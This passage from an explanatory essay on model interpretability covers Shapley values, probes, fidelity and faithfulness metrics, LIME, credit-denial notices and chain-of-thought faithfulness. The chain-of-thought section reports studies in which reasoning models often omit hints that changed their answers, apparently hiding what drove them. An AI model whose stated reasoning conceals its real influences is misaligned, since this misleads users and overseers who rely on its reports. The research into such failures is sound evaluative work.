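| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. If the absent $x_1$ is drawn independently, knowing $x_2$ leaves the expected output at 0.5. Revealing $x_1$ adds 0.5 in either order and revealing $x_2$ adds nothing, so the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. If the absent feature is instead inferred from the known one, seeing that $x_2$ is 1 implies that $x_1$ is 1. Whichever feature is revealed first then adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.25 and 0.25.

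The second calculation gives half the credit to a feature that the model ignores, which looks like a mistake. The first calculation also has a drawback, because it runs the model on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur. The model $g(x_1, x_2) = 11x_1 - 10x_2$ gives the same output as the original model for every case in the data, because $11 - 10 = 1$. Yet with independent draws, the Shapley values of $g$ at (1, 1) are 5.5 and −5. With inferred values they are 0.25 and 0.25, the same as for the original model.

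Independent draws therefore distinguish between models that make the same predictions on real cases. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a general difficulty that two equally accurate models can produce contradictory attributions for the same input. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the person wants to understand the formula or the data.

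### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers call the values from independent draws marginal or interventional, and the values from inference conditional or observational. The debate over which to use began with SHAP, the software that made Shapley values popular in machine learning. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced it in 2017, defined the values conditionally but approximated them with independent draws because conditional expectations are hard to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues objected that the approximation was already the right quantity, because intervening on an input means drawing the other inputs independently, and that the improvements made SHAP worse.

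Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither choice is right in general. They tested each on a task.

For the first task, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to the average, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. The risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result was more or less guaranteed because, in a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly how much the model's score changes when the feature is set to its average. The test confirms that interventional values describe the model, but it does not show that an applicant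 who followed the advice would be more likely to repay.

The other task was to find genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated the drug response as the sum of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes because they gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped in favour of a correlated one. This is useful to a biologist choosing genes for further experiments, but the values also give credit to inactive genes that correlate with an active one, so the genes they identify are only candidate causes. Chen and colleagues also found that the elastic net, a different linear model, spreads its weights over correlated genes, which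 makes the choice of Shapley value less important.

Credit for an unused feature can be informative in other ways. Chen and colleagues used a health survey of 25,535 people to train a model that predicts death within five years. Its inputs were age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it received a non-zero observational value because it correlates with the inputs. A bank could use the same calculation to check whether a lending model indirectly relies on an applicant's sex, although simpler checks for correlation would also work.

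By 2026 the argument had moved towards this division of labour but had not ended. Sarpong and Commey note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent. Gnasso develops a conditional method in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) but calls the choice "not a settled matter", because the two definitions measure different things. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, use the marginal definition by default. This suits users who want to know which inputs change the output. Users who want to know which features carry information about the output have to change a setting they may not know exists.

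Sarpong and Commey also warn that attributions become causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, which people rarely state. Janzing and colleagues need no such assumptions because they consider a different intervention, changing the model's input directly. Typing a higher income into the form changes one number, whereas actually earning more would probably change a person's savings and debts as well. Predicting the model's output in the second case requires knowing how these things affect one another.

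The choice may matter less to users than the debate suggests. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed eight versions of Shapley values to 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts, who together completed 3,735 case reviews. No version reliably improved their accuracy over having no explanation. People found the explanations clearest when the software drew each absent feature separately from its own distribution. Conditional values raised the odds of a more confident answer by 58% without a gain in accuracy.

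### Intervening inside a network

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. To find out what the activations represent, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from them, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it.

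The model with two identical features can be turned into a tiny network to show the difference. One internal unit copies $x_1$, another copies $x_2$, and the output is the first unit multiplied by 1 plus the second multiplied by 0. A probe on the second unit predicts the output perfectly, because $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. An intervention replaces a unit's activation with a chosen value and lets the rest of the network run as usual. At the input (1, 1), setting the second unit to 0 leaves the output at 1, while setting the first unit to 0 changes the output to 0.

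This happens in real networks too. Madsen and colleagues cite experiments in which probes recovered linguistic information very accurately even from randomised word representations, and others in which probes found features that a network had encoded but did not use.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often claim more than such evidence supports. They sort claims by Pearl's three levels of causal question, using the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests:

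- An association: certain activations predict whether the model will refuse. This supports the claim that refusal can be read from that layer, but an earlier part of the network might produce both the activations and the refusal.
- An intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This supports a causal claim about the prompts and changes that the researchers tried.
- A counterfactual: for one particular prompt that got past the model's safeguards, a certain change would have made it refuse. This supports a claim about that prompt only.

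Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data. This seems a little pessimistic about single cases, since researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt, which no doctor can do with a patient. But they cannot test every change on every prompt, and the claims people care about usually cover untested cases.

If an intervention works on the test prompts, researchers still can't conclude that they have found "the refusal mechanism" or that the intervention will work on a new kind of attack. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, where each number is meant to represent one concept. Researchers found a "refusal" feature in activations from chat-formatted text, but it did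 not carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text.

The kind of intervention matters as much as the prompts. Suppose two units both copy $x_1$, and the output is the larger of their two values. Switching off either unit alone has no effect, so a researcher who tests units one at a time will conclude that neither matters. When $x_1 = 1$, switching off both changes the output from 1 to 0. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, so finding the difference requires a magnet.

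Joshi and colleagues discuss the "pragmatic" view, held by some researchers, that interpretability methods should be judged by measurable results and not by whether they explain the model. They accept that these methods have had practical successes, such as making a model refuse by adding a particular direction to its activations. But they argue that past success doesn't show when a method will stop working, and that causal assumptions can help predict this. Their argument is fair where a system will meet new conditions, but it matters less to an engineer fixing one known fault.

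### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Madsen and colleagues turn these concerns into a criterion for attributions. It has two conditions, which they call agreement and validity.

Agreement means that the attribution predicts what an intervention will do before anyone runs it. Let $\ell_y$ be the score that a language model gives to a possible next word $y$. From the attribution alone, a researcher calculates the expected change in the score, $\widehat{\Delta \ell}_y$. They then carry out the intervention and measure the actual change, $\Delta \ell_y$. The attribution passes if

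$$|\Delta \ell_y - \widehat{\Delta \ell}_y| \le \xi,$$

where $\xi$ is a tolerance fixed in advance. If an attribution implies that hiding a word will lower the score by 2.0 and the score falls by 1.7, it passes with a tolerance of 0.5 and fails with a tolerance of 0.1.

An intervention is valid only if it produces inputs like those the model was trained on. A model that was not trained on text with blanks may react strangely when a word is replaced by one, and its reaction then shows little about how it normally uses the word. Tests that score an explanation by deleting input features have the same problem.

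With the two identical features, Shapley values can pass on agreement using an intervention that fails on validity. Suppose we treat each Shapley value at (1, 1) as a prediction of how far the output will fall, on average, if we redraw that feature at random and leave the other alone. Redrawing $x_1$ lowers the output by 0.5, and redrawing $x_2$ does nothing. The interventional values, 0.5 and 0, are exactly right, while the observational values are each wrong by 0.25. But half of the redraws produce an input in which the features differ, and the training data contains no such inputs. The only change that avoids them is to alter both features together, which cannot separate their effects.

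Madsen and colleagues solve this by training the model for the interventions. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learned by filling in hidden words, so a hidden word is a normal input for it. It also calculates each score as the sum of contributions from named concepts and a remainder. Removing a concept's contribution therefore changes the score by exactly the stated amount, and the tolerance can be zero.

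Even exact agreement doesn't guarantee that the concepts are named correctly. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept that the model has labelled "sports" but that also carries information about gender. The attribution would correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, but a reader would still misunderstand what was removed. The criterion also depends on the chosen tolerance and interventions, so an attribution is correct only for certain changes and to within a certain error.

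### Several causal accounts of one network

Even after a successful intervention, more than one account of a network may fit the results. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates from English into Spanish, where the word for "the" depends on gender. In its training data, every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el". The neuron might stand for "doctor", which would mean the model is guessing gender from the job, or it might stand for "male", and there may be nothing wrong. Switching it off has the same effect in either case. Sentences about female doctors and male nurses could show which account is right, but this dataset has none.

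Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart. A quantity is identifiable if every explanation in the class gives it the same value. The effect of switching off the neuron on sentences like those in the data is identifiable, but whether the translation is biased is not. More data helps only if it varies the right things. If every text that becomes more positive also changes topic, adding more such texts will not separate sentiment from topic.

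The problem also arises in practice. Madsen and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points find different sets of features. Autoencoders with random components also matched fully trained ones on some tests of causal editing, so success on those tests is weak evidence that the model uses the features they find.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who only wants to stop the translator from choosing "el" in sentences like those tested can switch off the neuron whichever account is true, but an auditor who has to decide whether the translator discriminates needs to know which one is true.

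## Fidelity: how closely an explanation matches the model

An auditor who cannot tell which account of a network is true can still check whether an explanation reproduces the model's outputs. For a surrogate, this only takes counting. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate $g$ gives the same output as the black box $f$:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[g(x_i) = f(x_i)\bigr].$$

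The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they differ. Guidotti and colleagues describe fidelity as an accuracy score that treats the black box as an "oracle", using its outputs in place of the right answers.

Suppose a bank tests a black-box model and its surrogate on 100 past applicants and knows who repaid. The black box correctly classifies 85 of them, and the surrogate agrees with the black box on 95. Because there are only two possible outputs, exactly one model is right in each of the five cases where they differ. If the black box is right in all five, the surrogate correctly classifies 80 applicants. If the black box is wrong in all five, the surrogate correctly classifies 90. The surrogate's accuracy must therefore be between 80% and 90%.

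A surrogate can thus be more accurate than the black box. This would be a good reason to use it instead, but that doesn't make the surrogate a better explanation. In the five cases where the two differ, the surrogate explains a decision the bank did not make.

A surrogate can also have high fidelity but explain little about the black box. If the black box approves 95 of the 100 applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has a fidelity of 95% but explains none of the refusals. Analysts can detect this by calculating fidelity for the refusals alone, where it is zero.

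### The same outputs for different reasons

Correlated features cause a harder problem. Suppose the black box refuses everyone with a late payment, and the surrogate refuses everyone with high debt. Of the 100 applicants, 40 have both problems, 55 have neither, and 5 have only one. The surrogate again has a fidelity of 95%, but the reason it gives for each refusal is wrong. An applicant with both problems who pays off their debt because of this explanation will still be refused for the late payment.

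The difference appears in the five unusual applicants, among whom fidelity is zero. If the test data included nobody like them, fidelity would be 100% and the analysts would have no warning.

People who take fidelity as evidence about a model's reasons assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this the model assumption, and Luo and colleagues also note that fidelity depends on it. The assumption is false in general, as the two lending models show. Fidelity is therefore better for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. A surrogate that often disagrees with the black box can't be a good description of it, but perfect agreement doesn't guarantee a good description.

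*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) divides fidelity into completeness and soundness. An explanation is complete if it contains enough information to work out the output for any input, and sound if it is true of the model. The high-debt surrogate is complete, because anyone can apply it to any applicant, but it isn't sound. The explanation "Late payments count against you" is sound, but it is incomplete because it doesn't give enough information to work out the output for every applicant.

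Markus and colleagues add that fidelity is guaranteed by design when people read the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody checks it. Their example is attention, a set of weights that a neural network calculates for the words in its input. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning. The two positions are compatible, because a short decision tree printed in full is the whole model and so can't misrepresent it, while attention weights are only one part of a network.

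### A surrogate for one prediction

A simple surrogate is more likely to match a complicated model if it only has to do so near one input. This is called local fidelity, and it is the idea behind LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a method for explaining any classifier.

To explain the label on an email, LIME makes many copies of the email with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The linear model uses only a few words, and their coefficients are the explanation. From a set of simple models, LIME chooses the surrogate $g$ with the smallest value of

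$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 \;+\; \Omega(g).$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of words it still contains, and $\pi_x(z)$ is its closeness to the original $x$. The sum measures how badly the surrogate matches the classifier near $x$. It uses squared differences instead of a count of disagreements because the classifier returns a probability. $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for up to $K$ words and infinity for more, so LIME looks for the best fit with at most $K$ words.

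Fidelity and simplicity conflict, as a small example shows. Suppose a spam filter returns 1 if an email contains both "free" and "prize", and 0 otherwise. An email can contain both words, only "free", only "prize", or neither. If these four cases count equally, the best surrogate that uses neither word always predicts 0.25 and has a total squared error of 0.75. A surrogate that uses only "free" predicts 0.5 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent, which reduces the error to 0.5. The best linear surrogate that uses both words reduces it to 0.25.

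Including more words in the explanation cannot reduce the error to zero, because the filter's output depends on both words appearing together, while a linear model adds a separate contribution for each. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear surrogate may fail if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the input, and suggest showing users an estimate of the fit. The units of the explanation can also be unsuitable. For images, LIME hides patches of pixels, and no set of patches can explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro".

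LIME can still expose serious faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from those about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. For one post, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

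Ribeiro and colleagues say that global fidelity implies local fidelity, but this holds only if the global match is perfect. A surrogate that matches the model for 95% of applicants can still differ from it for everyone who resembles a particular applicant, and the average does not show where these errors are.

### Faithful or merely convincing

Researchers can calculate fidelity directly only when an explanation is itself a model that produces outputs, and most explanations are not. Evaluating a heatmap or a paragraph of text requires the broader concept of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation of any form represents what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility as a further quality, defined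 as whether an explanation helps people achieve their goal.

An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, developers can train a second program to write explanations by imitating ones that people wrote. Its explanations may be very persuasive, but the program has learned how people justify such decisions rather than how the model makes them. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of it. If the judge believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

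Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that evaluations of faithfulness should not use human judgements of explanations, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions even though the highlights would not show how the model made its predictions.

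Jacovi and Goldberg also call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find. Explanations are approximations that lose information, so for some inputs they must differ from the model's actual reasoning. Anyone can discredit a method by finding one such input, and in 2020 many papers were doing so.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because an explanation that loses information is incomplete, in Markus and colleagues' terms, but not necessarily unsound. For example, "You would have got the loan with no late payments" leaves out nearly everything about the model and can still be exactly true. The argument is stronger against surrogates and heatmaps that people apply to many inputs.

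Jacovi and Goldberg sensibly advise researchers to grade faithfulness on a scale and to say when a method is faithful enough to be useful. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for one region of inputs but not another. They left the criteria for others to develop.

### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

Researchers already had several numerical scores for faithfulness. All of them change the input and watch the model's output, so they need no human judges. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the class it predicts, and let $R$ be the set of tokens (words or parts of words) that an explanation picks out as important. Write $x^{R}$ for the input with only those tokens left, and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input without them. Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced two scores for this kind of explanation:

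$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

An explanation is better when it has lower sufficiency, meaning the chosen tokens are almost enough to produce the original score, and higher comprehensiveness, meaning the score falls a lot without them.

These two scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model rates the review "masterpiece, not boring" 1.0 for being positive, and one explanation picks out "masterpiece" while another picks out "not". The model rates "masterpiece" alone 0.8 and "not" alone 0.3, so the first explanation does better when only the chosen word is kept. Removing "masterpiece" leaves "not boring", which the model rates 0.9, while removing "not" leaves "masterpiece, boring", which it rates 0.8. The second explanation therefore does better when the chosen word is removed, because the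 rating falls further.

| Chosen word | Score with only this word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "masterpiece" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

"Masterpiece" is the better explanation by sufficiency because it is nearly enough by itself to produce the model's prediction. "Not" is the better one by comprehensiveness because the other two words can replace "masterpiece" when it is removed.

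Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, is for feature attributions. An attribution $\phi$ gives each feature a number, and infidelity measures how well these numbers predict the effect of a change $I$ to the input:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The term $\phi^{\top} I$ is the predicted fall in the score, the term in square brackets is the actual fall, and $\mathbb{E}_I$ is the average over the changes the evaluator chose. Lower infidelity is better. In the review, suppose each change deletes either "masterpiece" or "not", with equal probability. Deleting "masterpiece" lowers the score by 0.1 and deleting "not" lowers it by 0.2, so an attribution of 0.1 to "masterpiece" and 0.2 to "not" has an infidelity of 0. An attribution of 0.8 and 0.3 has an infidelity of $(0.7^2 + 0.1^2)/2 = 0.25$.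 But the two words score exactly 0.8 and 0.3 on their own, so this second attribution is exactly right for a reader who takes each number to be the word's score on its own.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of these three scores can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model that has four features and outputs a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers this output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions, and calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness from the two features with the highest values in each.

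| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution ranks first on one measure. The first attribution matches the effect of removing each feature alone, yet it has the worst sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because the third and fourth features can largely replace each other. Removing only the third lowers the model's score by 2 points and removing only the fourth lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. The example doesn't depend on an especially odd model, since adding a feature never lowers the model's score.

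### Three choices behind every score

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements are to be expected. They rewrite eight existing scores in a common form and find that each results from three choices:

- Comparisons: which altered inputs to compare with the original. Sufficiency keeps only the chosen tokens, while comprehensiveness removes them.
- Assessment: what counts as a good result for each comparison. Comprehensiveness rewards a large fall in the model's score, while infidelity rewards a fall of the predicted size.
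- Aggregation: how to combine the results. Most of the scores take an average, but one uses the correlation between predicted and actual changes.

They conclude that faithfulness is an "incompletely specified" relation between an explanation and a model. Everyone in this debate agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model's behaviour, but a highlighted word is too ambiguous to be judged accurate or inaccurate. Highlighting "masterpiece" could mean that the word is enough for a positive score, which is nearly true, or that the score depends on the word, which is nearly false.

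The argument covers feature attributions and feature selections for single predictions, and scores that test a fixed model by changing its inputs. Shanklin and colleagues do not claim it applies to every kind of explanation. It seems right for the cases it covers, and the review example would be hard to account for otherwise.

Evaluators therefore have to justify their choice of score by how people will use the explanation. If a moderator wants to know whether deleting one word would make a post acceptable, comprehensiveness is the relevant score. Sufficiency is more useful to someone who wants a short extract that still supports the classification.

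### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on the notices that American lenders must send to people they turn down. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to state the "principal reasons" for a refusal. The official interpretation requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". It also forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason, but doesn't prescribe a method for finding them. In 2025, the federal consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on how this duty applies to complex algorithms, but the duty remains.

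Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons. It groups related features into factors that a lender can name in a notice, such as credit history. It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

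The procedure requires a reference profile. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated it with a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and to help applicants see where they fell short. One method suggested in the official interpretation also compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. The argument is good because an applicant who needed slightly less debt gains little from learning how they differ from somebody with an excellent record.

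The other choice is how to treat factors that act together, and the purpose of the notice does not determine it. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which the model scores applicants by their log-odds of default, so higher scores mean more risk. A short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the score, but only when they occur together. Past missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 each to the short history and the high credit use. A notice with room for two reasons will therefore name the missed payments and the enquiries.

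But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting anything named in the notice. If the entry for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create another. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are bad for this applicant. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not offer a replacement rule. They say that a lender who uses Shapley values needs to explain why a factor's share of responsibility should determine whether the applicant is told about it.

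### Are the scores simply unreliable?

The disagreements have made some researchers more pessimistic. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study that found some fidelity metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and another paper that doubted whether faithfulness is a sensible goal for some networks.

In the review example, sufficiency and comprehensiveness would disagree even if evaluators could measure both without error, because they are different quantities. Height and weight can likewise rank the same people differently.

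The pessimists have reason to doubt the numbers themselves. Almost no reviews consist of the single word "not", so the score of 0.3 may show only how the model reacts to strange text. Replacing the missing words with blanks might give a different score. Shanklin and colleagues could call this a different choice of comparison, but they concede that differences between removal methods may sometimes be measurement error. If the ranking depends on the removal method, and nobody can say why one method suits the purpose better than another, the score is unreliable for that purpose.

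The two views mostly apply to different disagreements. Evaluators can tell these disagreements apart by first specifying what the explanation is supposed to mean and which comparisons are relevant. Any large disagreement that remains is a problem with the measurement. The credit case also suggests that context will often rule out some scores but leave more than one to choose from. A developer with eight scores to choose from could publish whichever makes the product look best, so developers should have to choose and defend a score before they see the results.

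### Written reasoning from language models

Language models can explain their answers in words. Many write a chain of thought, which is text that works through a problem before giving an answer. They can also write an explanation when asked. Both usually sound convincing. Unlike a LIME explanation, a chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model processes this text as it produces the answer. It may still omit other influences on the answer.

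In the most common test of a chain of thought's fidelity, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that suggests an answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Anthropic ran this test in 2025 on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek R1. Its summary of the research, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, reports that Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and R1 in 39%.

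*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. When a hint changed the answer, the share of chains of thought that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all models, the share was 53.9% for hints that appealed to somebody's opinion and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer.

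A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress this information. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

These percentages depend heavily on who or what reads the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. A keyword search counted 74.4% as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models for the cases the search missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer and not just mentioned, counted 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked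 first of 12 models for faithfulness under the combined method but seventh under Claude's stricter standard.

Young attributes the gaps to the methods measuring different concepts, since a response can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues describe this kind of disagreement, and it fits the opinion hints very well. Of the 2,034 cases with opinion hints, 883 passed only the combined method and 2 passed only Claude's test.

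But different concepts explain only part of the disagreement, because the classifiers also make errors. A text that presents the hint as a reason must also mention it, so every case that passes the stricter test should pass the looser one. In Young's figures, 722 cases, about 7% of the total, passed the stricter test but failed the looser one, so at least one classifier was wrong in each. One possible cause is that the panel saw only the first 4,000 characters of each reasoning text.

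A mention also doesn't show that the model used the written steps. Researchers can test this by editing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. However, in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026), this test made 88.2% of a small model's steps look necessary, compared with 76.9% when the researchers intervened on the model's activations.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look at dependence throughout the chain. They first work out which earlier steps each step logically needs. They then measure how much the model's probabilities for a step depend on those earlier steps, $D_2$, and how much they depend on anything else earlier in the chain, $D_1$. The unfaithful share is

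$$\frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}.$$

If the fifth step follows logically from the second, for example, but the model's probabilities for it depend mostly on the third, most of that step's dependence counts as unfaithful. On mathematics problems and questions that need several facts, Liu and colleagues found that unfaithfulness in the final answer was associated with greater uncertainty, but its association with correctness was weak or inconsistent. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the written reasoning is faithful. The measure may be a little strict, because a step could depend on an earlier one for something harmless, such as notation.

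### Predicting a model from its explanations

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measure what explanations reveal instead of looking for failures. They argue that hint tests become less informative as newer models follow misleading hints less often. In their test, a language model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first model's answer about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The similar cases come from real datasets and differ from the original in at most two features.

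The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If the explanation raises the accuracy of the predictions from 70% to 80%, accuracy has risen by 10 of the 30 percentage points available, so the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is 33%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Explanations helped for every model, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. The average NSG was 42.8% for a diabetes dataset and 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

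Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did consistently better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The substitutes still produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from having any good argument for the answer.

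This test shares the main limitation of fidelity, since an explanation that helps someone predict the model's outputs may still give the wrong reasons for them. This is particularly likely when the features the model uses are correlated in the data with those the explanation names. Using real cases makes the test more realistic, but also makes these correlations more likely to hold.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because a model can give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues measured the effect of this variation for two models by asking the same questions repeatedly. A predictor that always knew the most likely answer could have scored at most 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness explains only part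 of the shortfall.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five models making predictions got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which someone who had read only the first answer would have had no reason to expect.

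## Trust: what it means and whether explanations produce it

Reading GPT-5.2's explanation of its first answer about the car could easily have made someone trust the model more without understanding it any better. Many papers still give trust as a main reason for making models interpretable, and Lipton asked what they meant by the word. One possible meaning is confidence that a model will perform well, but a sufficiently accurate model already deserves that confidence, so interpretability adds nothing. Another is the ease people feel with a model they understand, though that understanding may have no obvious use.

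### Whether accuracy is enough

An accuracy figure is a good reason for confidence only if people will use the model under the conditions in which it was tested, and using the pneumonia model for triage would have changed those conditions. Lipton allows for such cases with another sense of trust, confidence that a model will serve people's real objectives. His example is a model that forecasts crime to help police decide where to send officers. People might trust its forecasts to be accurate but not trust the model to account for racial bias in the data or the effects of over-policing some neighbourhoods.

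Even if conditions stay the same, overall accuracy doesn't show which cases the model gets right. Lipton says this matters when deciding whether to hand over control. Suppose a doctor and two models each read 100 scans, and each gets 90 right. One model misreads the same ten scans as the doctor, so the doctor would catch none of its mistakes by checking its work. The other misreads ten scans that the doctor reads correctly, so the doctor could catch them all.

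Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, extend this to a model that does no better than chance overall. Suppose a credit model is right about 45 of 50 salaried applicants but only 5 of 50 self-employed ones, so its overall accuracy is 50%. A loan officer who knows the pattern can still follow the model for salaried applicants and ignore it for the others or, better still, do the opposite of what it recommends for them. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell its correct answers from its mistakes.

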